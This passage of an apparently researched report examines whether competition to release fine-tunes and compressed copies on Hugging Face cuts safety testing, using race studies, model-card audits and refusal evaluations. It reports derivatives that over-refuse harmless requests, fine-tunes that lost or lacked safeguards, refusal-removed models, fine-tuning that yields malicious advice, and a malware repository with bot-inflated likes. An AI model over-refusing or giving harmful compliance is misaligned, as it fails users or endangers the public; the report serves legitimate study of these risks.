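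In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its X-ray data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine, but the Irvine team deposited its structure a week before Leiden did. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations over five years, while Leiden's appeared in the less prominent *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

On average, losing papers received 21% fewer citations than winning ones, or 44% of the pair's total. If citations measure the reward, s in the race models is about 0.79. Losing projects were only 2.6% less likely to be published, but nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the field's ten leading journals. Among papers in the same journal, the citation penalty was only 4%. Much of the advantage of being first therefore came from journal editors' decisions, and model hubs have no equivalent gatekeeper.

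Winning teams came from highly ranked universities somewhat more often than losing teams. Hill and Stein adjusted for this and other differences. If some advantage remained after the adjustment, the true penalty for losing would be even smaller than they estimated.

The 21% figure may understate what scientists stand to lose. These teams had nearly finished when a rival beat them, and leading journals rarely accept a paper submitted after a rival's has appeared. Scientists who lost a race also received 20% fewer citations to their later work, or 34% fewer if they were early in their careers.

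Reputation also affected each laboratory's share of citations. A well-known laboratory that beat a little-known one received 65% of their combined citations, while a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%.

Researchers overestimate both the risk of being scooped and the citations they would lose. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27%, but in the archive it was about 3%. The respondents expected a losing paper to receive 59% fewer citations than the winner, almost three times the measured penalty.

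These beliefs could matter more than the actual rewards. Suppose a rival is certain to be working on the same project, so g = 1 in the equation above. The fear-of-pre-emption term is then 0.12/Δ with the measured citation penalty and 0.42/Δ with the penalty scientists expect. If the winner took everything, it would be 1/Δ. The mistaken belief about citations alone makes the pressure to publish about three and a half times as strong as the measured penalty justifies. Releasers who wrongly believed that only the first derivative gets noticed would hurry too, even if later ones did almost as well.

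### Races in the laboratory and in simulation

Protein scientists did not enter races at random, so other researchers have studied the same choice in controlled experiments. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) showed participants a grid of 25 black tiles, each hiding one of two colours. Participants could turn over one tile per second and had to guess which colour was more common. If the first seven tiles show six of one colour and one of the other, guessing the colour seen six times is right about 88% of the time.

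Participants gained a point for a correct guess and lost one for a wrong guess, with each point worth 15 cents. Some played alone for 20 minutes. Others competed against the recorded performance of an earlier player and could neither gain nor lose a point on a grid that player had already guessed correctly.

In the final sample of 260 people, those who competed turned over fewer tiles and guessed less accurately than those who did not. In a pilot with 47 people, competitors turned over about four fewer tiles. Tiokhin and Derex also tested whether competition makes people work faster, which might make up for taking less care. Some participants had to solve an arithmetic problem before turning over each tile, but the results were inconclusive.

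The participants gathered less information even though a wrong guess could cost them money. A releaser may face no penalty for an unsafe derivative, which would make the incentive to check even weaker. But participants in the game could earn nothing after a rival guessed correctly, a harsher outcome than scientists faced when they lost a race.

In the game, a player facing a rival who guessed after very few tiles did better by turning over many before guessing, because the rival would often be wrong and leave the point available. This worked because the game immediately exposed wrong answers. On a hub, a careful releaser could similarly overtake a careless one if users could see that the earlier derivative was unsafe.

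In *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021) simulated many generations of scientists who choose how much data to collect for each study. Larger samples make results more reliable but take longer to collect, so a rival is more likely to publish first. New scientists tend to copy the methods of successful ones.

Rewarding priority led a simulated population of researchers towards smaller samples and less reliable research. This can happen without anyone deciding to cut corners, because people who happen to work quickly succeed more often and others copy them. Testing habits on a model hub could decline in the same way if newcomers copied the releasers with the most downloads.

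Giving more credit to the second team reduced the damage, and so did raising the fixed cost of starting each study, which discouraged scientists from running many small ones. Larger rewards for negative results made research worse, because scientists could earn them with small studies that failed to detect real effects. In an essay on the project, *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, Tiokhin reports that one reviewer found the main results "a bit inevitable given the assumptions". That objection is fair if the simulation is treated as evidence that races lower quality, but the simulation is more useful for working out which changes to the rewards might help or backfire.

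### What a convincing test requires

To show that a race lowers the quality of derivatives, a study would need a measure of rivalry, an independent measure of quality and a comparison group outside the race.

The measure of rivalry should reflect how much competition releasers expected when deciding whether to test. The number of rival derivatives that eventually appeared is a poor substitute, as the weak result for actual protein races suggests. A better measure might use facts known when the base model came out, such as how many derivatives its predecessor had attracted. Researchers have since applied Hill and Stein's framework to Hugging Face, but not to safety testing.

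Researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't rely on the releaser's word or the derivative's popularity. Refusal tests on every derivative and its base model would show how safe the derivatives are, but not whether their releasers tested them, since a releaser can publish a safe model without testing it or test an unsafe one and publish it anyway. To learn whether rivalry reduces testing, researchers would also need testing records or releasers' own accounts.

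Finding a comparison group is probably the hardest part. Popular base models may attract more people who want versions without safeguards, or may be harder to modify safely, so their derivatives could be less safe even if nobody hurried. Researchers would need a comparison group that modifies the same base models but gains little from being first, such as academic groups that release a derivative only when their paper comes out. If the safety of that group's derivatives fell just as much with the base model's popularity, a race would be an unlikely explanation.

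Random assignment can take the place of such a group. Researchers could ask releasers which safety tests they would run before publishing an imagined new derivative, randomly varying the stated chance of a rival. The answers would be hypothetical, but the survey would be cheap and would address testing directly.

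## What being first earns on a model hub

*Racing to Release* (Liu, Kang and Yang, 2026) applied Hill and Stein's framework to derivatives on Hugging Face. On average, derivatives released soon after their base model had more likes than later ones, and those released in the same week as many rivals had fewer. A reward for early release is one of the conditions for a race, so the size of the reward matters, as does whether something else could explain the difference in likes.

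### Measuring delay, crowding and recognition

Liu and colleagues collected records of 2,556,240 models on 3 February 2026. For each month of 2024, they took the 100 base models with the most downloads and looked for derivatives released within 365 days of each. They dropped derivatives that had both fewer than five likes and fewer than five downloads, because these were probably spam or automated uploads. This left 66,935 derivatives of 805 base models, an average of 83 each.

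Liu and colleagues used likes to measure the quality of derivatives, which lack the physical quality measures available for protein structures. They used the number of days between the base model's release and the derivative's as a proxy for maturation. They measured crowding as the number of derivatives in the sample that had the same base model and came out in the same calendar week. They used two download counts, the derivative's own and the base model's, to measure a project's potential.

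They then estimated this equation, with an adjustment for the month in which the base model came out:

log(likes) = α + β₁(days of delay) + β₂ log(crowding) + β₃ log(own downloads) + β₄ log(base model's downloads) + error

Each coefficient gives the difference in likes that goes with one variable when the others are equal. The percentages below assume natural logarithms.

| Difference between two derivatives | Coefficient | Difference in likes |
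|---|---|---|
| Released 30 days later | −0.0011 per day | 3% fewer |
| Released a year later | −0.0011 per day | 33% fewer |
| Twice as many derivatives that week | −0.0665 | 4.5% fewer |
| Base model has twice the downloads | 0.0597 | 4% more |
| Derivative itself has twice the downloads | 0.2988 | 23% more |

Liu and colleagues also ran the regression separately for each month's base models. Later release was associated with fewer likes in 11 of the 12 months. Crowding was associated with fewer likes in 10 months, and significantly so in seven of them. The pattern therefore doesn't come from one unusual month, though the effect of crowding is less consistent.

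The reported standard error implies a one-year penalty of between 28% and 38%. The true range is probably wider, because the standard error is calculated as if every derivative were independent, but derivatives of the same base model tend to do well or badly together.

The percentages also apply to small numbers of likes. Liu and colleagues probably added one to each count, because some derivatives in the sample presumably have no likes and zero has no logarithm. If they did, a derivative with three likes would have had one or two if it had come out a year later.

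### What a day of testing would cost

If these estimates are right, delaying a derivative's release by a day reduces its likes by about 0.1%, and delaying it by a week reduces them by 0.8%. It's hard to believe that anyone would skip a safety test to avoid such a small loss.

But the regression assumes the same percentage loss for every day of the year. Hugging Face reported in spring 2026, using work by Choksi and colleagues, that engagement with open models peaks almost immediately and lasts about six weeks on average. If interest in derivatives follows that pattern, most of the loss may fall in the first days or weeks, and a full-year average would not show this.

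Fading interest is also different from a race, because even a releaser with no rivals would want to publish while people are talking about the base model. In the earlier example with made-up numbers, a releaser without rivals waited 7.9 days and reached a quality of 0.98. If the derivative also lost 0.11% of its value per day, as in Liu and colleagues' estimate, the wait would shrink by about five hours. If its value faded with an average life of six weeks, the wait would fall to 5.5 days and quality to 0.94. Adding one rival to the original example cut the wait to 3.4 days and quality to 0.82.

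Liu and colleagues' coefficient on delay combines the effects of competition and fading interest. They could partly separate the two by checking whether late release reduces likes more in crowded families than in those with few competitors. If the reduction is the same in both, fading interest is the more likely explanation.

The study also doesn't compare derivatives that do the same job. A medical fine-tune released ten months after its base model may be the first of its kind, but the regression counts it as late. Hill and Stein compared teams working on nearly identical proteins and found that losing a race reduced scientists' citations by 21%. The equivalent on a hub would be to compare two compressed copies of the same model, in the same format and at the same number of bits. Without such a comparison, nobody can quantify the loser's share for derivatives.

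### Longer on the hub, more likes

Models accumulate likes over time, and Liu and colleagues had only each model's total likes as of a single day. If a base model was released on 1 July 2024, a derivative released that same day had 582 days to collect likes before the researchers counted them, while one released a year later had 217 days.

If likes arrive at a steady rate, the later derivative would have 63% fewer likes even with no penalty for lateness. If they arrive mostly in the first six weeks or so, both derivatives would already have nearly all the likes they would ever get, and time online would explain almost none of the gap. The measured gap of a third lies between these extremes, so time online could account for all of it or very little.

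Adding time online to the regression would barely help, because among derivatives of base models released in the same month, each extra day of delay means almost exactly one day less on the hub. A better study would count every derivative's likes at the same age, for example 60 days after release. Hugging Face publishes only running totals, so researchers would have to record them repeatedly.

The monthly regressions offer an easier way to check whether time online drives the result. If it does, the penalty for delay should be larger for base models from late in the year, because the last derivatives of December 2024's base models had between five and nine weeks to collect likes, compared with more than a year for January's. Liu and colleagues do not discuss whether it is larger.

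Other choices in the study probably make the reward for early release look too small. For example, the study controls for downloads, which are part of what a releaser hopes to gain. A derivative released a year late might get half the downloads it would otherwise have had, but the regression would compare its likes only with those of other derivatives that had equally few downloads. If downloads bring likes at the rate in the table, including the likes lost because of fewer downloads would raise the penalty from 33% to about 46%.

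The spam filter biases the sample in the same direction. It removes late derivatives with few likes and downloads, so the ones that remain are the more successful ones.

The estimate for crowding has a similar problem because it compares derivatives with equal downloads, which leaves out any downloads that rivals may take from one another. The likes each derivative received fell by 4.5% for each doubling of the number of derivatives in its family. They would have halved if the family shared a fixed number of likes, so the measured fall suggests much milder competition.

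### Delay is not time spent working

Hill and Stein measured time from when a team collected its X-ray data. Liu and colleagues measure it from the base model's release, whether or not the releaser has started work. Their variable therefore measures how late a derivative is, but it is a poor measure of how much care went into it. A compressed copy made in an afternoon, 200 days after the base model's release, counts as taking 200 days, while a fine-tune that someone works on full-time from the first day and publishes after ten days counts as taking ten.

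The study therefore doesn't test the central part of Hill and Stein's argument, that rivals shorten the work and so lower its quality. Testing this on a hub would first require checking whether releasers who expect more rivals spend less time on their derivatives. Liu and colleagues don't measure working time or estimate that relationship. The lower number of likes in crowded weeks could occur without hurried work, because users in those weeks have more models to choose from.

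Likes are also a poor measure of quality. Hill and Stein found that projects with high potential were lower in quality. Liu and colleagues found that derivatives of popular base models got more likes, as one would expect if more people see them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that likes measure recognition, and that judging quality would require technical benchmarks and safety evaluations. An unsafe derivative can be popular, and some users may like it because it complies with requests the base model refuses.

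The study is reasonable evidence that early derivatives get more recognition, but there is real doubt about how much of the difference early release causes. It provides no evidence that releasers spend less time on their work or that their derivatives get worse.

### The advantage of a known name

Liu and colleagues do not adjust for who released each derivative. A well-known redistributor probably has its software ready when a base model appears, and its followers will see and like whatever it publishes. Its derivatives would be early and popular even if timing had no effect on popularity. Comparing early and late releases by the same releaser would remove much of this problem.

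Established accounts attract a large share of users. According to Longpre and colleagues, three redistributors (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) received over 22% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Such accounts could benefit from users' habits or from software that directs users to their copies. A newcomer who publishes a model an hour before one of them might gain very little.

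Being early on the hub did not secure a lasting lead, however, at least at the level of whole developers. Longpre and colleagues found that Google, Meta and OpenAI together received between 40% and 60% of downloads before late 2022, but only a marginal share by 2025. Different developers took the lead as new kinds of models appeared.

Releasers can also win attention through work that takes time, such as documentation. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models in a separate sample of 66,909 from Hugging Face. It excluded models less than 180 days old, which may not have had time to collect a stable number of likes or downloads. The most-liked tenth had model cards with a median of 483 words, twice the length of cards in the bottom 80%. Popular models also had more code examples and more links to papers.

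Wu and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart using such features. Given one popular and one unpopular model, it would rank the popular one higher about 85% of the time, without using release dates. This doesn't prove that a longer card attracts users, because releasers may improve a card after a model becomes popular, and well-known developers may write longer cards from the start. But timing is clearly only one of several factors associated with success, and releasers who take an extra day to write clear instructions may gain more likes than they lose by the delay.

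### How little attention derivatives get

Most derivatives have almost no attention to lose. Before choosing their sample, Wu and colleagues had 967,002 models old enough and large enough to study, and only 7% had two or more likes.

Estimates of how concentrated downloads are differ widely. Hugging Face's spring report attributes 49.6% of all downloads to the 200 most downloaded models. Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage for 2,875 models, each of which was among the top 200 in at least one week, and the report probably took its figure from there. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) attributes 95% of downloads to 0.0015% of models. That would be only about thirty models, which is hard to reconcile with the other counts.

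For a race between derivatives, concentration within a model family matters more than concentration across the hub. Kahana and colleagues found that in the family of Alibaba's small model Qwen2.5-3B, two official versions received over 80% of downloads. The base model's developer therefore got most of the downloads, and those who released derivatives were competing for the rest.

A very unequal distribution of popularity can still make people hurry. A releaser probably wants their derivative to be one of the few that become popular, and releasing early might raise the chance of that considerably. Liu and colleagues' regression would partly miss this effect because it averages over tens of thousands of derivatives, most of which have few likes.

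The best derivatives are not always the most popular, so careful work may go unrewarded in a crowded family. Kahana and colleagues tested over 2,000 models from four families on mathematics, coding and general knowledge. On every task, they found "hidden gems" in every family, which they defined as models outside the most downloaded 1% of their family that ranked in the top 1% for performance and beat every popular one. The best Llama 3.1 8B derivative at school mathematics answered 96.0% of questions correctly, compared with 83.2% for the popular choice. In the Mistral 7B family, the corresponding scores were 80.7% and 40.6%.

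Some of these gains are less impressive than they seem, because picking the best of several hundred models favours those that scored well by luck. The overall gains in the two Qwen families were only 1.6 and 0.8 percentage points. Some derivatives may also have been trained on the test questions. But luck can't explain a gap of 40 points, so users do overlook much better models.

*Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) similarly reports that a model's popularity correlates only very weakly with its measured performance. The correlation was slightly positive for the models as published and slightly negative after the researchers trained them further. Visibility, familiar designs and social media advertising could all make a model popular regardless of how well it works.

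Neither study covered release dates, so neither shows that the popular models got that way by being early. But they do suggest that users have trouble recognising quality even when they want it and can measure it. A safety test is harder for users to notice than a better mathematics score, so it would probably do even less to make a model popular.

### Likes and downloads reward different things

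Likes and downloads often go to different models. Wu and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between likes and monthly downloads, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Only one model appeared in both the top 25 by likes and the top 25 by downloads for 2026, according to theCUBE Research.

The difference between likes and downloads matters most for compressed copies, where a race seems most likely. In Wu and colleagues' sample, compressed copies made up 14.7% of the most-liked models and 31.1% of the least-liked, but their share differed little when the researchers ranked models by downloads. People seem to use compressed copies without giving the releaser much credit. Being first could therefore strongly reward a redistributor who wants downloads, even if a study of likes found no such effect.

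Liu and colleagues do not separate compressed copies from fine-tunes when estimating the reward for early release. If compressed copies tend to come out first, they would add many early derivatives with few likes relative to their downloads, making early release look less rewarding than it is for fine-tunes.

Automated downloads inflate the counts most for small models, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026), but other usage data agree closely with downloads on broad trends. Downloads are therefore more useful for comparing large groups of models than for deciding which of two rival derivatives won.

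Both measures can be faked. In May 2026, someone published a malicious copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model under a nearly identical name. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, reports that the attacker copied the original model card almost word for word and added software that steals data from Windows computers. According to heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository*, the copy reached first place on the trending list within 18 hours, with over 240,000 downloads and 667 likes. Most of the likes came from automated accounts, and an early version of HiddenLayer's report described the downloads as probably inflated too.

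The case shows that a new upload can quickly reach the most visible place on the hub even if genuine users didn't put it there, though the attacker was not racing anyone to publish a useful derivative. Liu and colleagues' filter removes uploads with almost no likes or downloads, so it would not catch one whose publisher had inflated both counts.

### Releasers who say they hurried

In September 2024, Matt Shumer announced Reflection 70B, a fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.1, as the world's best open model. Outside testers could not reproduce its scores. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) quotes Sahil Chaudhary, whose company supplied the training data, admitting that the release was rushed: "We shouldn't have launched without testing." He and Shumer had not checked that other people could easily download and run the model.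 After Chaudhary fixed a fault in the test software, the model's score on one mathematics test fell from 79.7% to 70.8%, although another score rose slightly.

Chaudhary blamed enthusiasm about the model's results. Summiz's *Final Reflection 70B Update*, a machine-written summary of Shumer's video, instead cites rumours that a major laboratory was about to release a leading model. If that is accurate, Shumer feared being overtaken by a large company's new model, a pressure that a count of rival Llama derivatives would not have measured.

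Being first can matter to redistributors too. In July 2026, a Hugging Face user called satgeze announced the "first" copies of Tencent's Hy3 in a format suited to home computers, about 30 hours after the original came out. The copies were supposed to handle very long texts, but satgeze had not yet tested this and labelled them experimental. Later testing showed that the smallest copy got stuck in loops when reasoning, even on trivial questions.

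satgeze attributed the limited testing to hardware rather than to a race. The original model was too large for either of the two computers available, which slowed both building and testing. The announcement disclosed the missing tests, and satgeze promised to publish the results whether or not the copies passed. In the discussion that followed, satgeze said an earlier commenter's questions had prompted the use of a tougher test on another model. The tests under discussion concerned accuracy and reasoning, and nobody asked whether compression had changed what the model would refuse.

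Early copies can also be faulty because the software for making them is unfinished. In 2024, Fizzarolli warned a redistributor in *Tokenizer was broken in the PR when these were made, now fixed(?)* that some compressed copies would probably have to be remade from scratch. The redistributor had used a draft of the code with a broken tokeniser, the part that splits text into units for the model. Waiting for the finished code would have avoided the problem, but the reason for the early release does not appear in the exchange.

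These accounts don't show how common rushed releases are. People rarely explain a release that went well, and a releaser whose model has just failed may prefer to blame haste. The accounts do confirm that some releasers publish before finishing their tests, for reasons including excitement, a lack of hardware and fear of a rival.

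## How much safety testing derivatives receive, and whether a race explains it

Researchers have counted how many model cards discuss safety, but nobody has counted how many releasers test their derivatives for it. The model card count can overstate or understate testing, because a releaser can include warnings without having run any tests, or leave completed tests out of the card.

### What model cards record

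In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025) examined 456,545 ready-to-use models on Hugging Face in June 2024. They checked whether releasers had filled in each section of the model card, not counting template text such as "More information needed". Only 15.9% of the models had any description of an evaluation, and 2.2% had any description of risks or limitations.

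Rates were higher among 7,092 models whose releasers had also disclosed the model's size and training data. About 23% of these reported an evaluation and 7.9% had a section on risks. After adjustment for factors such as team size, models with a reported evaluation had about 2.5 times the odds of having a risk section. At these rates, that is roughly 14% of models with an evaluation and 6% of those without. Testing may not be what leads releasers to write about risks, though. Models with a carbon-footprint figure, which has no bearing on safety, had almost nine times the odds of having a risk section, so some releasers probably just fill in more of the model card.

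Safety documentation appears much more common among the most popular models. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026 and found safety-specific fields in 75.2% of them. They searched for words connected with a list of risks, and a keyword search cannot distinguish a test result from a disclaimer. They also report that many safety sections contain only general warnings and don't describe how the model was tested or how it failed. The share with published safety tests must therefore be well below three quarters, even in this group, which includes many base models from large companies.

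The best figures for derivatives come from Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*. They collected 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters made from four small base models, then used an AI model to classify the model cards that contained relevant keywords. It classified 147 cards, or 5.5% of the whole collection, as documenting safety-related intentions or measures. This count is generous, because in their list of the models they later tested, a card announcing the removal of refusals counts as having a safety note.

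Fewer than one in ten derivatives, and perhaps far fewer, therefore come with published safety tests. The number of unpublished tests is unknown. Reporting a good result takes only a sentence, so most releasers who report nothing probably ran no test. But some may have run a test and not reported it, either because the result was bad or because they thought nobody would care.

### What an untested fine-tune can lose

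Han and Takahashi also tested published derivatives of two base models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-1.7B. They favoured derivatives with informative model cards and chose models with a range of purposes, including a few that their releasers had deliberately made unsafe. They drew 12,538 prompts from 15 public test sets and scored the models on the roughly 40% not used elsewhere in the study. Three AI judges labelled the answers by majority vote.

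The table shows how each derivative's scores differed from those of its safeguarded base model, in percentage points. A negative number in the safety column means the derivative complied with harmful requests more often. A negative number in the last column means it refused harmless requests more often.

| Purpose of the derivative | Base model | Safety | Acceptance of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
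| General instructions | Llama | +6 | −1 |
| Calling other software (APIGen) | Llama | −1 | −1 |
| Removing refusals | Llama | −2 | −2 |
| Assessing cyber threats | Llama | −2 | +10 |
| Coding | Llama | −3 | +13 |
| Calling other software (v2-FC) | Llama | −6 | −2 |
| Conversation, with content-safety data | Llama | −14 | −1 |
| Using tools | Qwen | +18 | −30 |
| Checking content against rules | Qwen | 0 | −23 |
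| Following instructions, with harmful data | Qwen | −3 | −19 |
| Competitive programming | Qwen | −13 | −9 |

A derivative's purpose was a poor guide to its safety. The Qwen model for competitive programming lost 13 points, while another Qwen model, trained on harmful data, lost only three. Han and Takahashi conclude that the safety notes in model cards are also a poor predictor of how a model behaves.

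The Llama model trained on content-safety data is the strangest case, since its safety score fell by 14 points. In the layer that Han and Takahashi measured, this model and the Llama coding model both differed from the safeguarded Llama by 18.3%, exactly as much as the version that Meta released before instruction training. The other Llama derivatives differed by less than 4%. Both releasers probably started from Meta's earlier version, in which case their models never had the safeguards, and a quick test would have revealed this too.

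Apart from those two models and the one whose releaser removed refusals on purpose, the four remaining Llama derivatives changed in safety by between −6 and +6 points, with an average close to zero. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared popular derivatives with their base models. Fine-tuning doesn't reliably make a model less safe, but the releaser can't tell whether safety has improved or worsened without checking.

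A refusal test alone can also mislead. The Qwen model for using tools seemed much safer than its base model, but it also refused far more harmless requests. A developer who tested only harmful requests would have reported an improvement, even though it was partly because the model had become less willing to answer any request.

Small differences in the table mean little because the judges often disagreed. All three chose the same label for only 22% of the answers for which Han and Takahashi report the rate of agreement. Every model also received a standing instruction to refuse unsafe requests, which may have hidden some of the damage and could be why the model with its refusals removed scored only two points lower. Han and Takahashi selected the models by hand, so their results show that large unintended losses happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

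Training models to reason step by step raises similar concerns. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), small Qwen and Llama models with ordinary instruction training had unsafe rates of 6% to 22%, compared with 54% to 58% for two small reasoning models. These were different models, so the reasoning training may not explain the whole gap. A third reasoning model had much lower rates, though fewer of its answers were usable.

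Fine-tuning can also cause problems on topics unrelated to the training. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, describes models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code. Someone who checked only the code before releasing such a model would have missed the malicious advice.

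### Why a lack of tests is not evidence of a race

A race can reduce safety testing only where testing would otherwise have happened. If neither users nor the releaser values a safety test, the releaser will skip it regardless of how many rivals it has.

To show when rivals would matter, the table lists how much of the expected reward a releaser with a finished derivative gives up by waiting for a test. It uses the made-up rates from the earlier example, in which each rival needs ten days on average to get a working version and the releaser values a reward 1% less for each day it is delayed. The last column assumes that a releaser who loses the race still earns 79% of the winner's reward, as scientists who lose a race do in citations.

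| Length of test | No rival | One rival | Ten rivals | Ten rivals, loser earns 79% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.04% | 0.5% | 4% | 0.9% |
| 6 hours | 0.2% | 3% | 22% | 5% |
| 1 day | 1% | 10% | 64% | 14% |

Suppose that completing the test raises the derivative's value to the releaser by a fraction b. This could be because users prefer tested models or because the releaser would hate to publish something harmful. If the first to release takes everything, the test is worth the wait when

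b > exp(hD) − 1

Here D is the length of the test in days, and h = r + Nλ is the rate at which delay reduces value. For a six-hour test, b must exceed 0.25% with no rivals, 2.8% with one and 29% with ten.

Rivals therefore change the decision only when b is in the middle of its range. A releaser for whom b is zero never tests, and one for whom it is 50% tests even with ten rivals. If b is 10%, the releaser runs the six-hour test with up to three rivals but skips it with four or more. Finding out whether races reduce testing would require knowing how many releasers are in this middle group.

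The group is smaller when tests are quick. For a one-hour test against ten rivals, b only has to exceed 4.3%. The group is smaller still if losing the race does little harm. Liu and colleagues' *Racing to Release* found that a day's delay was associated with only about 0.1% fewer likes on average, although the drop may be larger in the first few days.

### Whether users reward safety testing

Hugging Face users rarely bring up safety. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, read 662 discussion threads about 38 of the site's much-discussed models. Only four threads concerned bias or content moderation, and some of these were complaints that moderation was too strict. Another 85 were about getting permission to download a model, 61 about running it from code and 53 about the quality of its output.

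People mostly go to these forums for help, so the threads are a better record of what goes wrong than of how users choose a model. Someone who rejects a model for lacking safety tests probably doesn't start a thread about it. The sample is also mostly well-known base models, whose developers may already have done the testing that users want. Still, if users were demanding test results from releasers, one would expect more than four threads.

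Popularity data also suggest that the reward for providing safety information is small. Among the 500 models that Chae and colleagues studied, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related terms a model card contained. But all of these models were already very popular, so the comparison can't show whether safety information helps a little-known model become popular.

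In a sample of 7,092 models, Chakraborti and colleagues found that those with more likes were slightly more likely to have a risk section in their model cards. The link was not statistically significant in a simpler version of the analysis, or among the models that entered a leaderboard. Even if the link is real, it may arise because releasers pay more attention to models that are already well liked and improve their cards later.

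Some users must care about safety testing, such as companies that build products for the public and have reputations to protect. Such a company might pay for a tested model or test the model itself. But a releaser who never learns why people chose a model has little reason to do the testing that such a company wants. For the typical derivative, b is probably close to zero unless the releaser personally cares about safety.

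### What a test costs in time and money

Basic safety tests are quick. *BarrierSteer* (2026), a paper on a method for making language models safer, includes running times for models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on two H200s, which are data-centre AI chips.

| Test | Running time per model |
|---|---|
| HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests | 6 to 54 minutes |
| XSTest, 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous | usually under 10 minutes |
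| Attacks that adapt to the model's defences | 30 to 40 minutes |
| General knowledge and school mathematics | 1 to 3 hours |

The three safety tests together take up to 104 minutes. Tests of knowledge and mathematics can take longer, yet many releasers run them because they want to publish the scores. Time pressure from a race therefore probably doesn't explain why they would skip HarmBench. A more plausible explanation is that they expect a high mathematics score to impress people.

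The machine time is also cheap. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) gives a rental price of $2 to $4 an hour for an H100, an older chip similar to the H200. At $4 an hour for each chip, 104 minutes on two chips costs about $14. H200s may cost more, but even at double the price the total would be under $30. Some tests of potentially dangerous abilities are cheap too. In the same paper, testing how well a 3-billion-parameter model finds security flaws in software took about 15 minutes and cost 82 cents.

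Under the made-up rates, if the winner takes everything, waiting 104 minutes lowers a releaser's expected reward by about 0.8% with one rival and 7% with ten. If losers earn 79% as much as the winner, the drop with ten rivals is 1.5%. A releaser could reduce this loss further by writing the model card while the tests run.

These estimates leave out the releaser's own time. A first-time user of HarmBench might spend a day installing it and learning to interpret the results, and that day would cost far more than the chips. With ten rivals, a day's delay makes it much more likely that someone else releases first. Testing is much easier the second time, so a race should discourage testing by newcomers more than by experienced releasers.

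Large models are another exception. satgeze, the Hugging Face user who released untested copies of Tencent's Hy3, had no computer that could hold the original model. For redistributors, the problem is the number of copies they publish. At the same rate, testing 24 compressed copies would take almost 42 hours and cost about $330. They might reasonably test only the most heavily compressed copies, which are the most likely to be damaged.

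### Other reasons for not testing

A lack of money is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of basic tests on small models, although practitioners told Chen and colleagues that testing was too expensive. If money were the main obstacle, companies should document risks more often than individuals do. Chakraborti and colleagues found no significant difference between companies and other releasers in their larger sample. Among leaderboard entrants, companies had about 80% lower odds of documenting risks. Companies may test privately and disclose little, perhaps on legal advice.

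Lack of skill or help is a more convincing explanation than a race. Individuals released about 88% of the ready-to-use models in the study, and larger teams were more likely to document risks. Chakraborti and colleagues also cite an internal Hugging Face study in which respondents called the risk section the longest and hardest part of the model card. Hugging Face's guidelines divide the work among a developer, an expert on social effects and a manager, so a person working alone has to fill all three roles.

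Some releasers probably rely on the base model's tests. This is riskier for a fine-tune than for a lightly compressed copy. It fails when the releaser starts from a version without safety training, because the developer's published results don't apply to that version. No survey has asked releasers how often they rely on the base model's tests.

Many models are hobby projects or exercises that nobody else was meant to use. Only about 5.5% of the ready-to-use models were part of any application on Hugging Face. The true share is higher because people can also use models elsewhere, but the people who released most of these models had little to gain from racing.

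The law seldom requires a test either. Chae and colleagues point out that disclosure rules in the European Union and California apply mainly to models trained with at least 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ computing operations, respectively. A hobbyist's fine-tune uses a tiny fraction of that. Chakraborti and colleagues found that models for medicine or finance were no more likely than others to come with a risk section, so releasers don't seem to take more care where mistakes could do serious harm.

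None of these explanations depends on having rivals, but a race can add to their effects. For example, a beginner takes longer to run a test, which gives rivals more time to release first.

### Leaderboards and risk notes

One result seems to connect competition with less attention to risk. From May 2023 to June 2024, Hugging Face ran the first edition of its Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked language models by their average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. Chakraborti and colleagues studied 789 entrants and found that when a model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, the odds that its model card discussed risks were 53% lower, after adjusting for the model's size, team and other characteristics.

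They suggest that a narrow focus on performance can make developers less accountable. This is plausible, but the leaderboard ranked a late entrant above an early one if it scored higher, so it was not a priority race. Developers had good reason to spend longer on a model if that would raise its accuracy, but no reason to spend any of that time on safety, which did not count towards the ranking.

Other figures from the same study make it harder to blame competition in general. About 8.7% of entrants documented risks, slightly more than the 7.9% in the wider sample. Chakraborti and colleagues treat repeated submissions of one model as a possible sign of competitiveness. If pressure to compete drove out risk notes, models with more submissions should have been less likely to have them. They were, if anything, more likely to have them, though the link did not meet the study's threshold for statistical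 significance.

The accuracy result is based on little data. Only about 69 of the 789 models (8.7%) documented risks, and the analysis used 24 variables to explain which ones did. Estimates from so few cases can change a lot when researchers add or remove a variable. The analysis also doesn't adjust for each entrant's base model. Fine-tunes of a strong base model would tend to score well, and their releasers might leave the discussion of risks to the original developer.

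The leaderboard result is therefore better evidence that developers neglect what a ranking leaves out than that they hurry. Giving them more time would not improve safety testing if they spent it raising their scores.

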